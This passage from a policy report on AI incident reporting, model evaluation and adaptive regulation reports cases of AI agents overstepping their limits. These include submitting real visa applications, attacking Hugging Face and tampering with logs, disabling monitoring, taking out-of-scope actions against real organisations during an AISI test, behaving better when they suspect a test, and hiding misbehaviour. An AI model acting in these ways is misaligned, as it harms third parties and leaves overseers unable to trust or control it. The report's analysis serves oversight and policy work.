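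Reaching the live site was an incident even though nobody was harmed, whereas cheating on the copy would have been a test result. The same rule would cover Anthropic's visa form case, in which Hoefer reports that the practice form failed to load and the model then found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications. It would also cover an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring, since the developer meant that control to stay in place.

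### Who should report?

Trajectory Labs is an evaluation firm, so a law that applies only to frontier developers would not have required it to report. Neely writes that no regulator had the mandate to ask for its account.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that thresholds based on training computation miss much of the danger from AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and the company may never learn what it does. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its setting and the tools it can use, and would extend reporting to the other companies in the supply chain.

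This would catch more incidents, but a computation threshold is easier to apply. Two companies could disagree in good faith about whether an agent that needs approval for every tenth action is autonomous. Small firms would also struggle with duties written for a company like OpenAI. Lawmakers could leave the heavier duties with frontier developers and ask businesses whose agents can access outside systems to file a brief report when something goes wrong.

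Criminals who release a worm will not report it, so the system also needs reports from victims. CSET recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reports from companies with an easily accessible channel for the public. Members of the public can notice harms that no company's monitoring detects, but they often cannot tell which AI was responsible, or whether one was involved. Their reports would be more useful if the agency grouped similar complaints before investigating each one.

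More reliable "agent attribution", which GovAI recommends, would help here. For example, an agent could carry an identifier that lets a website's owner trace it to its operator. The Philadelphia police could then have asked Anthropic about the false tip in July instead of hearing about it in October. Criminals could remove or forge the identifier, so attribution would work best for accidents caused by legitimate companies.

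### When does it pay to report?

A simple model shows why a company might stay silent even when the law requires a report. Suppose disclosing an incident costs the company *C*, in lawsuits, lost customers and regulatory trouble. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability *q* that it surfaces anyway. The company then pays *C* plus a penalty *F* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper when

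*C* < *q*(*C* + *F*), or equivalently *q* > *C* / (*C* + *F*).

If *C* is $10 million and *F* is $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, reporting pays only if the chance of discovery exceeds 91%. If a safe harbour cuts *C* to $1 million, that threshold falls to 50%.

That second figure applies if the cost falls for every company, including those that hide incidents and get caught. A safe harbour works much better if it protects only companies that report. A company then faces a cost of $1 million if it reports an incident and $11 million if it hides the incident and someone discovers it, so reporting costs less on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 9%.

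| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost if hidden and discovered | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine | $10 million | $11 million | 91% |
| New York's maximum for repeat violations | $10 million | $13 million | 77% |
| California's fine, with costs cut for everyone | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |
| California's fine, with costs cut only for companies that report | $1 million | $11 million | 9% |

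The EU can fine much more. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the 3% maximum is $300 million, so reporting is financially worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above about 3%. California's fine does not apply to developers below the law's revenue threshold. For them *F* is zero, so under the formula they have no financial reason to report. The same is true of near misses where reporting them is voluntary.

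The chance that an incident will be discovered varies widely. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their accounts on the same day, and Neely attributes their openness to the certainty that the other party would publish. When an agent misbehaves on its developer's own network, there is no other party to publish an account. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks that databases built from media reports probably capture a small fraction of harmful incidents. If the chance of discovery is 10% and disclosure costs $10 million, then without a safe harbour the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $90 million to make reporting the less expensive choice.

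The model leaves out several things that favour reporting. Courts and customers may punish a cover-up more harshly than the original failure, employees may refuse to keep quiet, and many managers will obey the law even when it costs them money. On the other hand, a regulator may impose less than the maximum fine, or none.

More importantly, the model assumes the company knows about the incident. A company that expects reports to be expensive can also save money by not looking for incidents. Raising the fine for hiding incidents would not fix this and could make it worse. The law would also need to require monitoring, which OpenAI has asked California to do.

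### Should the law protect companies that report?

Hoefer explains why lawyers may resist candid reporting. A good report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details help people prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

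American policy favors both incident reporting and legal liability. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), published that same month, describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

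By late November, though, the task force was urging federal agencies to offer at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter, describes this as part of a plan to limit liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The proposal would therefore help a victim such as Hugging Face more clearly than it would help a developer whose agents carried out the attack.

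Companies also need to know that the protection will last. US legal protections for businesses that share cyberattack data with federal agencies were due to expire in December 2026, and 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). A lawyer could reasonably hesitate to approve a frank report if a lawsuit might come after the protection lapsed, unless the law clearly still covered earlier reports.

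A safe harbour could shield negligence. A developer could cut its monitoring budget, deploy an agent and then avoid punishment for a resulting incident by reporting it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs liability protection with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Those sanctions would discourage false reports, but they would not punish the carelessness that caused an accurately reported incident.

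The protection could have limits, like aviation's, which excludes crimes and accidents. A law could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records. It could deny protection to companies that report late, repeat a failure they had promised to fix, or knowingly run an agent without working safeguards. Victims should still be able to sue for their losses, since they never agreed to bear them so that the industry could learn.

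Those limits would weaken the incentive the safe harbour gives to report. If regulators account for only $2 million of the $10 million cost of disclosure, waiving that entire share still leaves $8 million. Under California's maximum fine, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 73% before reporting cost less than concealment. A safe harbour narrow enough to be fair to victims therefore cannot replace larger fines or better detection.

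TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* describes SAFE, a proposal backed by more than 120 organisations that would have companies report agent incidents much as pilots report near misses. TinyFish objects that SAFE lacks the features that made pilots willing to report honestly, including protection from enforcement and a separate body to hold the data. A trial could test whether protection improves reporting by offering it first for some kinds of near miss. Regulators would need to check whether the reports contained more useful detail, because a rise in numbers could just mean that companies were filing trivial reports to obtain protection.

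### Who should see the reports?

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator did anything. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot who once reported himself to NASA argues that AI reporting will succeed only if confidential reports lead to public lessons. Other pilots can learn from his mistake without knowing his name. He had flown into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had been cleared to enter.

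One workable legal arrangement would be to give different people different information at different times, rather than publish everything or nothing.

| Recipient | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people and organisations | What the AI did to them and how to limit the damage | Immediately |
| Regulator | A short first account, then the cause | By a fixed deadline |
| Other developers | The weakness and how to fix it | Once a fix exists, or sooner if attackers already know |
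| The public | What happened, who was responsible and what changed | After the urgent danger has passed |

Some weaknesses have no fix. If a certain style of question gets past the safeguards of every leading model, waiting for a complete repair could delay disclosure indefinitely. The regulator could set a deadline for disclosing that the problem exists, but withhold the wording that exploits it. It could also name the company when an incident caused serious harm, but withhold the name for voluntary near-miss reports.

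### What evidence should companies keep?

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes and work back to the records an investigator would need. They divide the causes into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how someone built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
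- *Contextual factors* come from the task and surroundings, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

One incident can involve all three. Suppose an office assistant agent reads an email containing hidden instructions and sends a customer's private data to a stranger. The developer may have failed to filter incoming text, the email supplied the instructions, and the agent mistook them for a command from its user. An investigator with only the final message could not tell how much each contributed.

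Ezell and colleagues call for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. They separate what a company should put in its report from what it should retain and give investigators on request. This keeps the first report short and limits how much private data the agency has to hold.

Investigators will need more than conversation logs to explain some failures. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. To test an explanation like that, investigators would need records of the changes and ideally the old versions of the model.

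GovAI wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. SAFE lists nine categories, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. TinyFish warns that institutions can miss events that leave no evidence of the listed kinds. The rules could reduce that problem by also requiring companies to keep anything else they relied on in their own investigation.

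Companies have to store the logs where the agent cannot alter them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with theirs. They also have to keep the logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine. Longer storage creates a privacy risk, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that replacing names with pseudonyms may not be enough. A company could delete most users' text after a few months, keep the record of the agent's actions longer, and suspend all deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

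Investigators can draw the wrong conclusions even from complete logs. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise the problem. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide bad behaviour. Investigators should therefore check an agent's written reasoning against its actions.

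### Who should investigate?

The developer can investigate an incident fastest because it has the records and the people who understand them, but it also has the strongest interest in findings that make it look good. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU's reporting regime does not require them. The Hugging Face case supports this recommendation because outside investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked, but had to accept limits on what they could examine.

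CSET goes further and proposes a permanent, independent agency for significant AI incidents. An agency could choose its own questions and build experience from one case to the next. But it would take time to set up, would compete with AI companies for staff, and might have too little work in years with few serious incidents.

Until such an agency exists, a regulator could keep a list of approved outside investigators, choose one for each serious incident and bill the developer. The regulator would have to set each investigation's scope, because otherwise the developer can exclude awkward questions. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. These standards should cover the prospect of future work from the developer as well as current payments. Developers could still investigate minor near misses themselves, while the regulator re-examines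 a random sample.

### How do lessons reach other companies?

An incident report helps only the agency that receives it unless the lessons are shared. GovAI's last recommendation is to make developers plan how they will fix a failure, have someone check that they carry out the plan, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons. Checking matters because a company can promise better monitoring after an incident and then quietly postpone it when the next release is due.

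Some leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute says the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and found it unclear how the companies use it. A private channel lets companies exchange details that would be dangerous to publish, but a hospital or small software firm outside the group may learn nothing from it.

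Companies and research groups suggested broader reporting channels in their March 2026 submissions to NIST, summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). They proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE, the catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number, and the use of existing centres through which companies in sectors such as finance and energy share information about cyberattacks. Anthropic and Microsoft also said that existing federal incident definitions do not fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it had been granted.

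A catalogue works well for a flaw in a particular tool, which the owner can repair and then mark as fixed. It works less well for a model's unwanted behaviour, which may appear only with certain instructions and return in the next version. For such behaviour, other developers need a test they can run on their own systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a useful notice would have described a test in which agents could gain by tricking the scorer, so that other developers could check whether their agents also tried to break into a system to learn how to trick it.

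NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes plans for further work on collecting evidence, sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The plans came out of a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. Responsibilities need to be settled early because a deployer that receives a warning about a model may be unable to change it, while the developer that can change it may not know who is using it.

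## What can model evaluations tell a regulator?

A regulator that wants warning before an incident has to rely on model evaluations. There are four main kinds. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and tendency tests measure what it does when nobody is steering it towards a particular answer. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections. Human uplift tests measure whether people do better with the model than without it.

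| Kind of test | Example | What a good result justifies | What a bad result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model break into a practice network? | Believing that these testers, with these tools, could not get it to | Treating the model as dangerous unless it has strong safeguards |
| Tendency | Does it take harmful actions nobody asked for? | An upper limit on how often it does so in similar situations | Restricting the model until the developer finds and fixes the cause |
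| Safeguards | Can experts get it to answer a forbidden request? | An estimate of the effort an attacker would need | Assuming that determined attackers will also succeed |
| Human uplift | Do novices complete more laboratory work with it? | A limit on how much it helps people like those in the trial | Stronger safeguards, or access only for vetted users |

Passing a capability test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than failing is of what it can't. A model that breaks into a practice network once has the ability to do so, even if its other attempts fail. If it never gets in, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and other testers may later succeed. Frontier developers' capability thresholds depend heavily on such tests, so a regulator should ask how hard the testers tried before it accepts a low score.

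Tendency tests also work for present harms. To check a hiring tool for bias, testers can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicants' names, which suggest different groups. A clear gap between the groups' results would justify ordering the provider to correct the tool, because only the names differed. A pass would apply only to the groups and jobs tested. The test could also miss a tool that marks people down for something more common in one group, such as a career break.

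Testers need a lot of data to detect small differences in how often a tool shortlists each group. Suppose it shortlists 12% of one group and 10% of another. Testers comparing two separate sets of applicants would need about 3,800 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would usually need fewer if they used matched pairs. Regulators can also check the results of a bias test against the employer's real decisions.

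The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models for both kinds of harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, among other subjects. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The test is based on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech, so its results should apply to ordinary use better than results from a test with invented questions.

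### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they see none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

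After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million clean trials. Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, since 3,000 rude replies would be far less serious than 3,000 lethal doses.

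A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.47%, so a company has a reason to repeat the test until it gets no failures. Doing so makes the bound invalid. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, but if the company runs the whole test 20 times and reports the best result, its chance of reporting no failures is about 64%. A regulator that relies on company tests should therefore require a record of every run, including those before the last fix.

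### Why does real use break the assumption?

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often get their 1,000 trials by running 20 prompts 50 times each. If the model tends to fail every time or succeed every time on a given prompt, they have in effect run 20 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

The mix of requests in a test can also differ from the mix in real use. Suppose a model fails on a fifth of questions about children's medicine, and these questions make up one in 1,000 test questions but one in 20 real ones. A test of 1,000 questions has about an 82% chance of finding no failures, which would suggest, with 95% confidence, a maximum of about 3,000 failures per million uses. A million real uses would produce about 10,000. More trials with the same mix would eventually reveal the problem but would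 still understate how common it is. The product people use may also differ from the tested model, because deployers add their own instructions and connect it to other software.

A failure rate measured on random requests is least reliable for predicting attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it once can post it online for anyone to use. Regulators therefore learn more about safeguards from the effort needed to break them than from a failure rate.

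The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort by how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to a UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. Several hours of work may deter a casual user but would hardly deter a criminal group or an intelligence service.

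### Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, unlike medicine, where policy often draws on randomised trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. AI models outperform experts on many written biology tests, and the trial examined whether this translates into practical help for beginners, a question that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

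In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

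On the study's main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

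So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" therefore does not mean AI made no difference, and a regulator would do better to use the range.

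The trial is still good evidence that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which beginners would have struggled to notice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might have got more help from the same models. Participants also didn't have to do some of an attacker's work, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so we can infer little from the trial's success rates about how many people could carry out a whole project.

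The trial's results apply to the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because models will improve and people will get better at using them. A regulator deciding about a model released in December 2026 would need a new trial, and this one was published about six months after its last session.

### What if the model suspects a test?

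A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model often considered whether it was being tested.

Anthropic has used tools that read its models' internal states, and had a judge model score how far awareness of a test shaped what each model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema found that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

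How much tests understate misbehaviour depends partly on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a developer sees misbehaviour in 2% of its tests, and the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspected 43% of the tests, the misbehaviour rate in the rest would be about 3.5%, but if it suspected 95%, the rate would be 40%. Developers could estimate the effect of this suspicion by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that give a test away, although a model may pick up on clues that the developers have not noticed.

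A developer can respond to a bad result by arguing that the model thought nothing in the test was real. This issue came up after an AISI test in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, and this range applies only to that test and those settings.

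Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that attacks real people because it wrongly thinks they are simulated is still dangerous.

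Newer models did better in this scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. Until this is resolved, a regulator should not treat a better score on a tendency test as proof that a new model is safer. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk are another reason for caution.

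### How do tests enter the law?

In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company is exempt from this testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is practical because few such evaluators exist, but a company that does not search very hard could also benefit from it.

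Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do so to check a company's compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability. These evaluations may well take place after people have started using the model.

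The US federal government tests some models before release, though no statute requires companies to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for this testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The testing centre in the Commerce Department, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

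President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second process, run mainly by security agencies. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A voluntary framework then lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The release to partners may itself come some time before the public release.

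These tests measure capabilities, and the order mentions only cyber capabilities. A model could pass them and still discriminate against job applicants or take harmful actions nobody asked for. Keeping the tests secret stops companies from training their models to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good.

The White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release is also secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 60 pages in full, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, in response to a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with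 foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House's plan for vetting AI models would exempt some cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. The exemption would be sensible if those models were well below the danger threshold. If one were not, testing before release would matter even more than usual, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

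In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House to strengthen their internal controls and undergo independent audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce it.

### Is the US arrangement a licensing system?

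The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. An essay on the legal website Just Security said that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticised the order for outlining a workable system but failing to make it mandatory.

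On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access, and the models did not return until July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

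The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence. It says OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary approval of frontier models. Their agreement carries some weight because the Center objects mainly to unchecked presidential power, while the Foundation's prediction came before the government intervened.

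The critics are right about the pressure on companies, but the system may lack the clear rules that "licensing" implies. An applicant for an ordinary license knows which tests it has to pass, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. The government has stopped one AI release and delayed another, and the public does not know what standard, if any, either model failed to meet. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that declined to submit a model. If the government let it release the model anyway, the case for calling the system voluntary would be much stronger.

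The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A judge could then ask how many times the government tested the model, whether the tests resembled real use, and how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

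## How can rules keep up with systems that change within months?

If Congress passed a law creating a power to restrict AI models, the models it had in mind might be out of date before the law took effect. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

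In the first month, the hospital could switch off the triage tool in an afternoon, but would have seen only about eight under-rated patients. Ten years later, the hospital would know the tool's error rate very well, but might have cut its nursing staff and trained the remaining nurses to rely on the tool.

The "evidence dilemma" in current AI policy is a faster version of this problem. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues attribute it to how fast AI changes. Acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, so the rules, as well as the technology, can become hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that the first design and governance choices for the internet had lasting effects.

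Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can notice soon and correct easily. If a regulator knows equally little about two models, it could therefore reasonably be stricter about the one with published weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

### Which tools do lawmakers have?

In adaptive regulation, a rule includes a plan for its own revision from the start. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, found few American health, safety and environmental programmes that both work to produce new knowledge and revise their rules in response to it. One is air pollution regulation, where the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main standards, and the science behind them, every five years, though the agency has often finished late.

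| Tool | How it works | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An agency re-examines the rule by a set date | SB 53's yearly review of its definitions | Nobody has to act on the result |
| Sunset clause | The rule expires unless lawmakers renew it | US protections for sharing cyberattack data, due to expire in December 2026 | A useful rule lapses because lawmakers are busy |
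| Adjustable threshold | An agency can change a number without a new law | The European Commission can amend the AI Act's computation threshold for the most capable models | Companies lobby the agency |
| Outside standard | The law relies on a standard that another body updates | The technical standards that support the AI Act | The standard is late or becomes weaker |
| Regulatory sandbox | Companies try out products under supervision | The UK's sandbox for financial firms | The regulator learns little that applies elsewhere |
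| Capability trigger | A duty starts when a model can do a stated thing | The US order under which the NSA's director identifies "covered frontier models" | The tests miss the ability |

If lawmakers do nothing, a rule that is subject to review stays in force, while a rule with a sunset clause expires. A sunset clause therefore helps whichever side would rather have no rule, because that side only has to block the renewal. It suits an emergency power better than a safety duty that a rich industry dislikes.

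A rule with a capability trigger takes effect when a model shows a dangerous ability, so rule-makers don't have to guess when that ability will arrive. Frontier developers' own thresholds already work this way. But the trigger depends on someone testing for the right ability at the right time, and a model can cross the threshold between tests.

Lawmakers can also leave the details to companies by requiring each one to analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them, without dictating the controls or the result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that this approach works best where companies differ a lot and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The plans can change as fast as the technology does, although a company may also use that freedom to save money.

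Some evidence suggests that this approach can work. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in 14 states that had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals. Factories under the rules cut their toxic releases by more than the others did. However, regulators could measure those releases in pounds every year, and there is no such measure for catastrophic AI risk.

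### What has California's "trust but verify" law learned so far?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He then convened an expert group. Its report, by Bommasani and colleagues, proposed the "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks what they disclose. It also recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. SB 53 attempts this, so it is a fair test of whether adaptive regulation works for AI.

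California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* schedules only a narrow review of the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company determine early, ideally before training starts, whether the law covers it.

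Those criteria favour a computation threshold, since a company knows roughly how much computation it plans to use. But Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of the ability it was meant to capture, because the efficiency of algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, four years later. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's illustration, the same drop would take less than two years. As computation gets cheaper, the fixed threshold will also cover more and more companies that are far from the frontier.

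The yearly review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident" that kept the Hugging Face attack out of the state's reports. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department would consider only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, about six weeks before the attack. The department can still take the attack into account on its own, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

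A recommendation doesn't change the law until the legislature acts on it. If lawmakers adopted a new definition during 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the attack. In those 18 months, a developer that released a model every three months would have released six. California can pass urgent bills that take effect immediately, but these need a two-thirds majority.

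An earlier draft of SB 53 had a faster mechanism. It let the attorney general issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covers. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this power among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
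- limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm

The last of these may well have decided the Hugging Face case. It also made the law less useful as a source of evidence, because the state learned about the year's most informative incident from the companies' public announcements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

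There is a reasonable case for leaving the definitions to the legislature. The attorney general enforces the law and would be tempted to widen its reach if given the power to change them. California's legislature is also fairly quick. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that busy state legislatures pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, but still criticizes SB 53 because it "lacks updateability". This criticism matters more for a federal version of the law, because updates would have to wait for Congress.

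So far, California has moved faster outside its scheduled review than through it. On 18 November 2026, four months after the attack, the state published recommendations that go far beyond three definitions. Under the proposals, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

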